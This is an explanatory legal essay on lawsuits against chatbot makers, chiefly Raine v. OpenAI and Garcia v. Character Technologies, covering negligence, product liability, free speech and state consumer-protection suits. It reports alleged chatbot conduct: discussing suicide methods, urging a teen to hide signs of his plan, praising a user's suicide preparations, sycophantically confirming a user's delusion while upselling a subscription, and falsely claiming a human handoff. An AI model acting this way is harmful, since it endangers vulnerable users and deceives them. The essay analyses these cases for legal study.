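If there is a duty, the next issue is how much care is enough. A company can take reasonable care and still have a product that sometimes goes badly wrong. In a 2025 case in Georgia, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT invented an accusation against him. The judge found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care by working to reduce such errors and repeatedly warning about them. Holding it liable just for operating a system that can make mistakes would be "strict liability, not negligence", as quoted by Bar and Bench.

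The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If B is less than P × L, leaving out the precaution is careless. The formula makes clear which facts matter, although juries seldom do the calculation. In California, they simply consider what a reasonably careful person would have done.

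Imagine a chatbot service that handles 500 million ordinary conversations a year and 20,000 in which someone is at acute risk of suicide. The operator could install a safeguard that detects risky conversations and makes the chatbot refuse to discuss methods, give the number of a crisis line and offer to connect the user to a person. Suppose the safeguard costs $4 million a year to run, catches 80% of the dangerous conversations (16,000) and prevents one death for every 1,000 it catches. It would then prevent 16 deaths a year, a benefit of $160 million if we value each life at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use.

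The safeguard will also interrupt people who are in no danger, such as novelists and students writing about suicide prevention. If each false alarm costs the user $20 in annoyance and lost time, the result depends heavily on how often they happen.

| False alarms among ordinary conversations | Conversations interrupted a year | Total yearly burden | Value of deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | $5 million | $160 million |
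| 1 in 100 | 5 million | $104 million | $160 million |
| 1 in 50 | 10 million | $204 million | $160 million |

At the lowest rate, about three in four alarms are false, but the safeguard is still worth far more than it costs. It would pay for itself if it prevented just one death every two years. At the highest rate, an operator could reasonably decline to install it and look for a more accurate one. All of these figures are invented. The estimate of deaths prevented is the least reliable, and in a real case each side would bring experts to dispute it.

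Ending the conversation might be worse than redirecting it. If the chatbot stopped replying, it might prevent the same 16 deaths but contribute to six others by leaving people alone when they are most at risk. Negligence law would then favour redirection. The parents in *Raine* want OpenAI to introduce age verification and parental controls, and to end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). OpenAI could reply that ending a conversation is itself dangerous, but that doesn't excuse a chatbot that continues the conversation by discussing methods.

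Repeated warnings about one person make it easier to justify reviewing that person's account. OpenAI can fairly say that its staff couldn't read every flagged conversation when more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, but it could rank the accounts for review. Suppose that a user with hundreds of flags has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in the next month, and that a $50 review by a trained employee would cut that risk by a tenth. The expected benefit is $1,000, or 20 times the cost. If the allegations about Adam's flags are true, this may be the simplest argument for breach, because it doesn't depend on OpenAI having a duty to watch every user equally closely.

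In their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the Raines also allege that OpenAI could stop dangerous conversations and send messages for human review, and that it already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. A court order from another case shows that OpenAI can at least lock out an individual. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a San Francisco judge temporarily required OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended after his ex-girlfriend alleged that ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her. The order didn't decide whether OpenAI had been negligent.

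After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents whose teenagers may be in distress, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. California doesn't allow juries to use later improvements as proof of negligence, since that would discourage companies from making them. The family can still use the new controls and alerts to show that a precaution was feasible, if OpenAI disputes that.

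### Weakened rules and long conversations

In the amended complaint, the Raines accuse OpenAI of removing a safeguard, which is a more serious accusation than lacking one. Early versions of ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm. The Raines allege that in May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction to let users "feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". They say that in February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". They also allege that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and that his messages about self-harm increased tenfold.

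The timing suggests a causal link, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have written more under any rules. The 2024 change is also easier to defend than the complaint makes it sound. OpenAI may have had a good reason to keep the conversation going, since a flat refusal can feel like rejection to someone in crisis. OpenAI also told the model, in guidelines published that month, to encourage users to seek support and to give them crisis resources. The family's better point is that a rule against enabling self-harm has to keep working for as long as the conversation continues.

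In a blog post on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training can degrade as a conversation gets longer. Testing only single messages would miss this problem, which affects the heaviest users most. OpenAI published the post four months after Adam's death, so the family needs evidence that the company knew about the weakness before he died or would have discovered it with reasonable testing.

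In four of the first eight coordinated cases, the plaintiffs also claim negligence per se. Under this doctrine, a court can presume a lack of care, without weighing costs and risks, if the defendant broke a statute meant to prevent this kind of injury. The plaintiffs cite a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. They would have to show that the company acted deliberately, which is difficult when its software produced the words. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) explains that operators of companion chatbots must now have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. This rule fits chatbots better, but it took effect only after Adam had died.

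### Suicide and the chain of responsibility

Causation has a factual part and a legal part. The factual part requires that the defendant's carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm, which normally means the harm would not have happened without it. OpenAI denies that this was true of Adam's death. It said in its answer that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and other serious risk factors that began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

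Adam's earlier risk of suicide doesn't settle causation, because someone can be at risk for years without dying. The question is what probably would have happened if ChatGPT had responded with reasonable care. Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, and the most important allegation may be that ChatGPT told him not to. If a jury believes that his family would have seen the sign and acted, it could find that this reply removed a real chance of rescue.

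The software referred Adam to help at least 100 times, which supports OpenAI on breach because it shows that the company had taken a precaution. But the referrals also show that the software repeatedly detected the danger, which makes it harder for OpenAI to explain why other replies allegedly did the opposite. If Adam kept ignoring the referrals, OpenAI can argue that one more would have changed nothing. The family then has to show that a stronger step, such as refusing to discuss methods or having a person review the conversations, would have worked.

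Even if the family proves all of this, OpenAI can still rely on a traditional rule that suicide is a voluntary act that breaks the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death. Courts reasoned that a person who chooses to die, knowing what the act means, is the real cause of the death. The rule dates from a time when suicide was a crime, but courts still apply versions of it.

The rule that suicide breaks the chain of causation has several exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that a careless defendant can be liable if the carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. If the person could still understand and control the act, the suicide broke the chain. The court was stricter with defendants who had set out to cause serious distress. Hospitals, psychiatrists and others whose job includes protecting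 a patient from suicide also can't escape liability on the ground that the patient did what they were supposed to prevent.

The exception in *Tate* seems to fit *Raine* poorly. Planning over several months suggests a degree of control, although a court might hesitate to say that a depressed sixteen-year-old was choosing freely. The family has a better argument in the principle behind the rule for hospitals. If OpenAI had a duty to take care over its replies to suicidal users, and suicide was the main danger that made careless replies wrong, it would be strange to treat the suicide as an unforeseeable event that ends the company's responsibility. Winning on duty would therefore help the Raines considerably on causation too.

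Other cases in the proceeding raise the same problem in different ways. Zane Shamblin was 23, so his lawyers can't rely on his being a minor, but the chatbot's words came very shortly before his death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) recounts that when he indicated early one morning that it was time to end his life, the chatbot replied with praise and a farewell.

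OpenAI's fallback defence is comparative fault, under which a court divides responsibility among everyone whose carelessness contributed to the harm. The company blames the harm at least partly on Adam's "failure to heed warnings, obtain help, or otherwise exercise reasonable care". According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, it also blames other people for not responding to his distress and argues that he broke terms of use that prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

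In California, comparative fault reduces the damages but doesn't defeat the claim. If a jury valued the parents' loss of their son's companionship at $10 million and assigned 60% of the fault to the company, 25% to other people and 15% to the son, the company would pay $6 million. The jury would compare the son's conduct with that of a reasonable child of the same age, intelligence and experience. Some American courts don't reduce damages when the defendant's duty was to prevent the suicide.

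The terms of use seem to be the weakest part of this defence. A clause clicked past months earlier is unlikely to deter someone in a suicidal crisis. The clause also suggests that OpenAI foresaw this use of its product, which the Raines need to prove.

### A delusion without a physical injury

Allan Brooks, another plaintiff in No. 5431, spent 300 hours with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a new mathematical formula. According to published accounts of his chats, he asked many times whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT assured him it was. He is an adult, he eventually recovered from the belief, and nobody was physically hurt. He alleges emotional, financial and reputational harm.

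Causation is in some ways easier to prove for Brooks than for the Raines. His case involves no suicide that could break the chain of causation, and the chat logs record how his belief in the formula grew. OpenAI can still argue that Brooks was already vulnerable. It may also be fairly easy to show what a careful company would have done, since the chatbot could have told him that the formula didn't work.

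Damage is the difficult element, and it depends on duty. California law imposes no general duty to avoid carelessly causing emotional distress. The state's Supreme Court held in *Potter v. Firestone* (1993) that someone without a physical injury can recover for distress only if the defendant breached some other duty or had taken on a duty that concerned the person's emotional condition. The distress must also be serious, meaning more than an ordinary person could be expected to cope with. A psychotic episode would probably qualify, but months of embarrassment and broken friendships might not. Courts are also reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence, so a user who left a job because of a delusion may get nothing for the lost salary.

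A chatbot's marketing and design could matter a great deal to whether the company owes its users a duty of care for their emotional wellbeing. A company that sells a companion to lonely people has arguably taken on responsibility for their emotional condition, while one that sells an assistant for homework and spreadsheets has a better argument that it hasn't, even if its users confide in it. Brooks's case falls in between, because he used a general assistant that allegedly behaved like an admiring friend.

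Learned Hand's formula counts all foreseeable harm, including harm to the mind. If a safeguard prevented 1,000 serious delusions a year, each doing $50,000 worth of harm, a careful operator would spend up to $50 million a year on it. But if people like Brooks can't sue successfully, the operator has little financial reason to spend anything. The opposite worry is that people become distressed after conversations of every kind, and compensating all of them would make it risky to offer any chatbot that discusses feelings or encourages an unusual idea.

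Some plaintiffs are trying to avoid having to prove a physical injury by bringing claims that don't require one. Paul Hebert, who alleges that ChatGPT harmed him psychologically in 2025, has sued for intentional infliction of emotional distress as well as for defective design and failure to warn, according to Tech Observer. On the distress claim, he would have to show outrageous conduct and at least reckless disregard for the distress it was likely to cause, which is much harder to prove than carelessness.

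## Whether a chatbot is a product and its output protected speech

Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for an injury caused by a defect in its product even if it took reasonable care. Unlike in a negligence case, the jury judges the product rather than the company's conduct. California's Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a piece of wood flew out of a home workshop tool and hit a man on the head. The court wanted manufacturers to bear the cost of such injuries because the people who suffer them can't protect themselves.

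The parents in *Raine* and many of the other plaintiffs claim strict product liability as well as negligence. Strict liability does not require them to prove carelessness, but they must still prove a defect and causation.

Lawyers usually distinguish a fault in one unit, such as a cracked bottle, from a faulty design that every unit shares. This distinction is hard to apply to chatbots because the same model can answer the same message well one time and terribly the next. Every user gets the same model, so its tendency to produce terrible replies is part of the design, and plaintiffs generally describe it that way. A company might instead call such a reply a rare fault in a sound design.

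### Two tests of a design

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The plaintiffs in *Raine* rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*.

The consumer expectations test works best for extreme replies. In the suit over Zane Shamblin's death, which the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) summarises, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT romanticised his suicidal thinking and praised his preparations. Jurors can tell without expert help that people don't expect this from a chatbot. Slow sycophancy is harder to judge, because most people have no firm idea how often an assistant should disagree with them over two hundred messages. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court reserved the test for designs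 that jurors can assess from everyday experience, so a judge might not allow it in a case about a delusion that developed gradually. The test also makes a well-known fault easier to defend, because consumers expect less once they learn that chatbots flatter people.

Under the other test, jurors weigh a design's risks against its benefits. They consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product. This resembles Learned Hand's formula, but *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) made the test more favorable to plaintiffs in California. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. Jurors can also judge the design in hindsight. Many other states require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design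 existed.

A sycophantic model has benefits. People enjoy using it, and many prefer it to a blunter one, as Ibrahim and colleagues found. But it should be compared with a less sycophantic chatbot, since nobody is proposing to have no chatbot. OpenAI plainly had an alternative to the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because it went back to the older model within days. An alternative to GPT-4o as a whole is harder to show. OpenAI could ask which design the plaintiffs would have preferred, and whether a less warm model would have driven away people in distress who might have accepted a referral.

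California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule against using later improvements to a product as evidence of negligence doesn't apply to strict liability claims. A plaintiff making such a claim could therefore try to use OpenAI's finding that a new version of GPT-5 handled difficult conversations better than GPT-4o.

### Failure to warn

A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. In California, a manufacturer must warn of dangers that it knew about or could have discovered from the best scientific knowledge available when it sold the product, but it need not warn of obvious ones. This part of strict liability is close to negligence because it depends on what the manufacturer could have known.

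A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes covers invented facts, but it doesn't warn users that the chatbot tends to take their side, or warn parents that its safeguards may weaken in a long conversation.

The plaintiff must also show that a warning would have changed what happened. A label saying that a reply comes from an AI may not protect the user much, given Cheng and colleagues' results. But a parent who reads a warning can take the phone away, as Megan Garcia said she would have done.

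### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, allegedly became addicted to Character.AI and fell in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. According to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, his mother's complaint alleged that the chatbot drew him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. In February 2024 he asked the character whether she wanted him to come home to her. The chatbot answered yes, and he killed himself moments later, according to Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

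In October 2024 Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in a federal court in Florida. The founders had worked on the underlying technology at Google before leaving to start the company. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's model and rehired both men. Garcia complained about the app's design as well as its words. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) objected to a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

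The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. On 21 May 2025 Judge Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She dismissed one, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because she didn't consider the conduct outrageous and the company had not directed it at Garcia herself. The legal scholar Eric Goldman goes through the order claim by claim in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* and thinks much of it is wrong.

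### Services and ideas

Strict liability covers products, but Character.AI argued that it supplied a service made up of intangible content. Courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter*, the mushroom encyclopedia case, the appeals court said a book's content isn't a product, however dangerous its mistakes. If readers could bring strict liability claims over ideas, publishers would have to guarantee that everything they print is safe to act on.

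But the same court accepted that an aeronautical chart can be a product, since pilots use it much as they use a compass, and suggested software that fails to work as designed might be one too. People use chatbots both as something like a book, when they ask for an opinion on a novel, and as a tool, when they rely on a crisis feature. Shamblin's family alleges, according to McGuireWoods, that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing him over to a human when no human was there. That looks like a malfunction, which a jury could assess without judging any ideas.

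Judge Conway treated the app as a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not where the claims concerned ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that defects such as the lack of age checks and of a way to report problems had made the harmful conversations possible. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, the same reasoning appears in federal litigation over social media addiction, where the judge examined the platforms' features instead of asking whether software in general can be a product.

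Goldman calls the distinction between the app and its ideas "completely nonsensical", because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He has a point about sycophancy, which involves both the app and its ideas. A plaintiff can describe it as a mechanical tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, and can measure it without judging the belief. But to prove that it injured anyone, the plaintiff has to show the jury particular sentences and argue that they were bad. Push notifications and a missing age check fit Judge Conway's category of app defects much more easily.

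OpenAI has described ChatGPT in the coordinated California cases as a "software based service". The National Law Review says this description will decide the cases if a court accepts it. It would decide the strict liability claims, but the families could still sue for negligence, because negligence law also applies to services.

### Section 230

Section 230, a federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why people usually can't sue a social network over another user's post. A company loses this protection for content it is responsible for creating or developing, even in part.

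The best argument for applying Section 230 to chatbots is that other people supply nearly all the material. Models learn from text that other people wrote, the user's messages steer each conversation, and on Character.AI, users also write many of the characters. But the model then composes sentences that none of those people wrote, in a style that the company's training encouraged, which looks a lot like creating content at least in part.

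Character.AI didn't rely on Section 230 in its motion. *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, by the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, reports that the statute has not been central in suits against AI companies generally. It points to two remarks from 2023, neither of which binds a court. Altman appeared to tell a Senate hearing that companies like his shouldn't depend heavily on the law, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court argument that it may not cover AI output.

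Plaintiffs can also avoid a Section 230 defence by suing over the company's own design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents alleged that a Snapchat filter showing a user's speed had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't protect Snap, because the claim concerned the filter and not anybody's post. The defence might still help a chatbot company if the harmful material came from the user who wrote a character rather than from the model.

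A company that attributes a chatbot's words to other people will find it harder to claim the same words as its own expression in a free speech defence.

### Speech

The First Amendment limits what the government can do about speech, and this includes awarding damages, because a court has to order them. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court threw out damages awarded to a soldier's father against a church that had picketed near his son's funeral. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment likewise barred Garcia's suit. In its motion, which George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reproduces, the company compared her claims with failed suits over music, films and video games.

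Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". In her view, the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, the Free Speech Center reported, so it could have raised the defence again once there was evidence.

Free speech groups thought the ruling was a serious mistake. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed a joint brief in the case. EFF argues that chatbots' output can reflect the expressive choices of the people who make and use them, and that without protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that early decisions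 about a new technology can remain the default for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the ruling.

The danger EFF describes is real, and it would be strange if a paragraph about politics lost all protection because it came from a chatbot. The opposing argument is that the First Amendment protects people's expression, and that nobody at Character.AI chose to say anything to Sewell. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt about whether a platform that leaves content decisions to an AI is still expressing a human view. These points don't fully answer the argument from users' rights, because a listener can have an interest in words that no one intended.

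A finding that chatbot output is speech wouldn't end these lawsuits, because courts sometimes punish speech that helps cause a death. The most useful comparison may be *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), about a man who posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged strangers to kill themselves. Minnesota's Supreme Court held that the state could make it a crime to assist a suicide, including with words, but not merely to encourage or advise one. If courts applied that distinction in civil suits, claims that a chatbot supplied methods would be likely to succeed. Claims that it validated someone's despair, which are the ones that concern sycophancy, would be less likely to. A court might still allow them if the user was a child or if the chatbot was responding privately to one person in a crisis.

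Some alleged defects, such as the lack of age checks, hardly involve a message. Goldman replies that choices about an app's design are expressive too, and that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks if the First Amendment forbids the government to require them. A month after the *Garcia* ruling, the Supreme Court's decision in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) weakened the second argument by upholding a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify users' ages. Character.AI is not a pornographic website, but the complaint alleged that its chatbots had sexual conversations with a child.

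### What the ruling left open

| Issue | Judge Conway's decision | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The app is one, where the claim concerns a defect in the app | Whether the app was defective, and which defects count as ideas |
| Speech | Not prepared to call the output speech at this stage | Whether it is speech, and whether liability would then be constitutional |
| Warning | Garcia's allegation that she would have acted on one is enough | Whether a warning would have reached her |
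| Google | Garcia may sue it as a maker of a component and for aiding the company | What Google knew and did |
| Section 230 | None | Whether it covers a chatbot's replies |

*Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), by Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, describes the ruling more broadly, presenting the core issue as whether the language model itself is a defective product. The order was about the app, and it did not decide whether the app or the model was defective.

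Goldman fears that the decision on Google could make anyone who supplies a model to another developer strictly liable for whatever that developer builds. The order doesn't go quite that far. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, Judge Conway relied on allegations that Google had contributed technology to the app's design and "substantially participated" in integrating its models. A company that only sells access to a general model has a better defence.

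### The January 2026 settlement

Character.AI and Google agreed "in principle" in January 2026 to settle several of the families' suits, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story in Egypt Independent, reports that there were five cases, including Garcia's. Jones reports that the court dismissed *Garcia* in October 2026.

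The *Garcia* settlement binds only the people who signed it. Because the case settled, nobody proved that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death, and Character.AI never got another chance to show that its output was speech. Appeals courts make most of the law that other judges have to follow, and none seems to have ruled on *Garcia*. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that the company had no automatic right to appeal when it lost its motion. Other judges may find Judge Conway's order persuasive, but they don't have to follow it, and the California judge in charge of the OpenAI cases may well disagree.

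A parallel suit in Texas was even less informative. In October 2025, a magistrate judge let one child's strict liability and negligence claims resume after an arbitrator decided they didn't belong in arbitration (Mealey's, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit*, 2025). Less than three months later, the parties asked the court to pause the case because of a settlement that would probably resolve similar cases too (Mealey's, *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit*, 2026).

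The families had good reasons to settle, since a trial would have been slow, painful and uncertain. But companies have the most reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, so plaintiffs' strongest cases may be the least likely to set a precedent.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In the filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It had between $50 million and $100 million in assets and, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, more than $50 million in debt.

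A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026), for example, reports that a judge paused voice actors' case against the AI company Lovo in May 2026. Someone with an injury claim against Character.AI now has to submit it in the bankruptcy and will usually be paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. If Character.AI still owed the families settlement money when it filed, their claims would generally have the same priority.

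Suppose the company's assets sell for $52 million and $22 million of that goes to lenders and professional fees. If the remaining claims total $120 million, each creditor gets 25 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $10 million claim gets $2.5 million. The $52 million is roughly what bidders have offered, and the other figures are invented. Insurance might pay some claims separately.

The company's blog post *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names the winning bidders. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition would take over the platform for more than $32 million, and Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain other assets. The bankruptcy court has not yet approved either sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

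Character.AI is asking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, the new owner won't inherit the old company's liabilities, so people the app has already harmed will generally have to seek compensation from the sale proceeds. Anyone the app harms later can sue the new owner over its own conduct. The filing doesn't normally protect other defendants, so a claim against Google as the maker of a component could be worth more than one against Character.AI.

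A coalition of states has asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data, and models trained on it, from the sale. The company says no under-18s' accounts or associated data will go to Smirks and Pangs. But as Jones points out, deleting a child's chats doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. It is still unclear whether Character.AI trained its models on Sewell's chats.

### Laws that call chatbots products

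Legislatures can settle by statute whether a chatbot is a product, without waiting for a court. Maryland's SB 827 would make a chatbot a product in certain liability suits. It is unclear whether the bill has been enacted, because BillTracker's *Consumer Protection and Product Liability* (2026) labels it "chaptered", meaning enacted, but also lists a March 2026 committee hearing as still to come.

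The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law. It had apparently not passed by 30 November 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) still urged Congress to create a duty of care for chatbot companies.

The European Union has gone further by expressly treating software, including AI systems, as a product in its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive also covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, which could help someone with a diagnosed psychotic illness but no physical injury claim compensation. Like Judge Conway, the EU's lawmakers distinguished software from information, so European courts may face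 the same argument about whether a sycophantic reply is a fault in the program or just information.

In the United States, a statute of this kind would defeat only the first of the three defences, and plaintiffs would still have to prove a defect. A state statute can't override Section 230, which is federal law, and no statute can override the First Amendment.

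## Deceptive safety claims: cases brought by attorneys general and regulators

The three defences from the product liability cases are much weaker when a state sues a chatbot company over its advertising. Consumer protection law covers services as well as products. Section 230 doesn't protect a company's own statements, and under *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980) the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertisements. By late November 2026 at least twelve states had sued OpenAI, and most of those suits centre on what the company told the public about safety.

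### Deception and unfairness

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, sets out the usual definitions of deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. Leaving out an important fact can be deceptive, as can stating a false one. A practice is unfair, even if it misleads no one, if it causes substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided and that its benefits don't outweigh.

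Suppose a company advertises to parents that its chatbot never discusses suicide methods, but in the company's own tests it does so in one out of 50 long conversations. A bereaved parent who sues for negligence has to show that the chatbot's replies were a substantial factor in the death. An attorney general can show deception with the advertisement, the test results and some reason to think that parents would care about the difference, even if no child has come to harm.

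| What the claimant must show | Deception | Unfairness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading statement or omission | Yes | No | No |
| A lack of reasonable care | No | No | Yes |
| Injury | Detriment to consumers, such as paying for something the company misdescribed | Substantial injury, actual or likely | Actual injury to the claimant |
| That the chatbot caused one particular person's injury | No | No | Yes |

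The Federal Trade Commission also treats a factual claim as deceptive if the company lacked a reasonable basis when it made the claim. The agency used this rule against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000. A chatbot company that calls its product safe for teenagers could face the same demand for evidence.

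### The suits of 14 October 2026

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on the same day. The states share lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common, according to Bernard and Hendrix. The suits are modeled on the states' litigation against Meta over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram, which ended in August with an $18 billion settlement and new safety measures, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

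The states are suing OpenAI under their own statutes, including Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act and Kansas's Consumer Protection Act (Carolino, 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*). Nebraska is also suing under a law on age-appropriate online design, so its case doesn't depend only on what OpenAI advertised.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it was harmful. They say it created a false appearance of safety through its non-profit status, a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for its app. They also dispute claims that ChatGPT is trustworthy and reliable, citing dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice.

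Some of these claims are easier to challenge than others. Courts allow boasts that are too vague to check, which lawyers call puffery, and a statement that safety is core to OpenAI's mission may qualify. An age rating is more specific, and parents base decisions on it. Florida's complaint quotes another statement aimed at parents, that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". OpenAI can point to the word "helps", but a court would ask how a reasonable parent understood the whole sentence.

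The states also have to compare each claim with the product as it was when the claim was made. Florida cites researchers who posed as teenagers and got detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting and self-injury from ChatGPT. They published their results in August 2025, a month before OpenAI introduced parental controls, so the results are good evidence against an earlier promise of safety but much weaker evidence against one from 2026. Florida also cites a study in which chatbots supported, 90% of the time, a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her room for a month. That figure covers several chatbots and doesn't show how often ChatGPT did so.

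### Sycophancy and simulated emotion as evidence

The states present sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways to manipulate users, keep them talking and make them dependent. Florida makes the strongest claim, describing sycophancy as a feature OpenAI designed to draw people into deeper conversations. That claim is hard to reconcile with the April 2025 update, which OpenAI withdrew within days, or with Yang and colleagues' finding that models are already sycophantic before anyone trains them on users' preferences.

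Florida's complaint also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio alone doesn't show how much of the agreement was sycophantic, because that depends on how often "no" was the right answer.

Florida doesn't need to prove that OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model, though. If the company advertises a reliable adviser and sells one that tends to confirm whatever the customer believes, the advertisement may mislead people whatever the engineers intended. Allan Brooks's case shows how this could work. According to the complaint, a former OpenAI safety researcher found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. It also told him that he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory, and he bought one. Brooks will find it difficult to recover for months of delusion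 in negligence, but a false statement that sells a subscription is an ordinary consumer protection problem. (He lives in Canada, so Florida would need similar evidence from its own residents.)

Florida also makes a bolder claim about simulated emotion, arguing that ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language falsely represents it as having human characteristics. The legal test is what a reasonable consumer would believe, and most adults who open an app with "GPT" in its name know that they are using software. The argument is stronger for teenagers, because the Federal Trade Commission judges a practice aimed at a particular group by its effect on a reasonable member of that group. But OpenAI could raise its free speech defence again, because the alleged deception is in the chatbot's replies rather than in an advertisement.

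### Children's data

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires many online services to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The law applies if the service is directed to children or the operator actually knows it is collecting a child's information. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13 in the state, starts collecting data before anyone creates an account, and uses its memory feature to store what children reveal.

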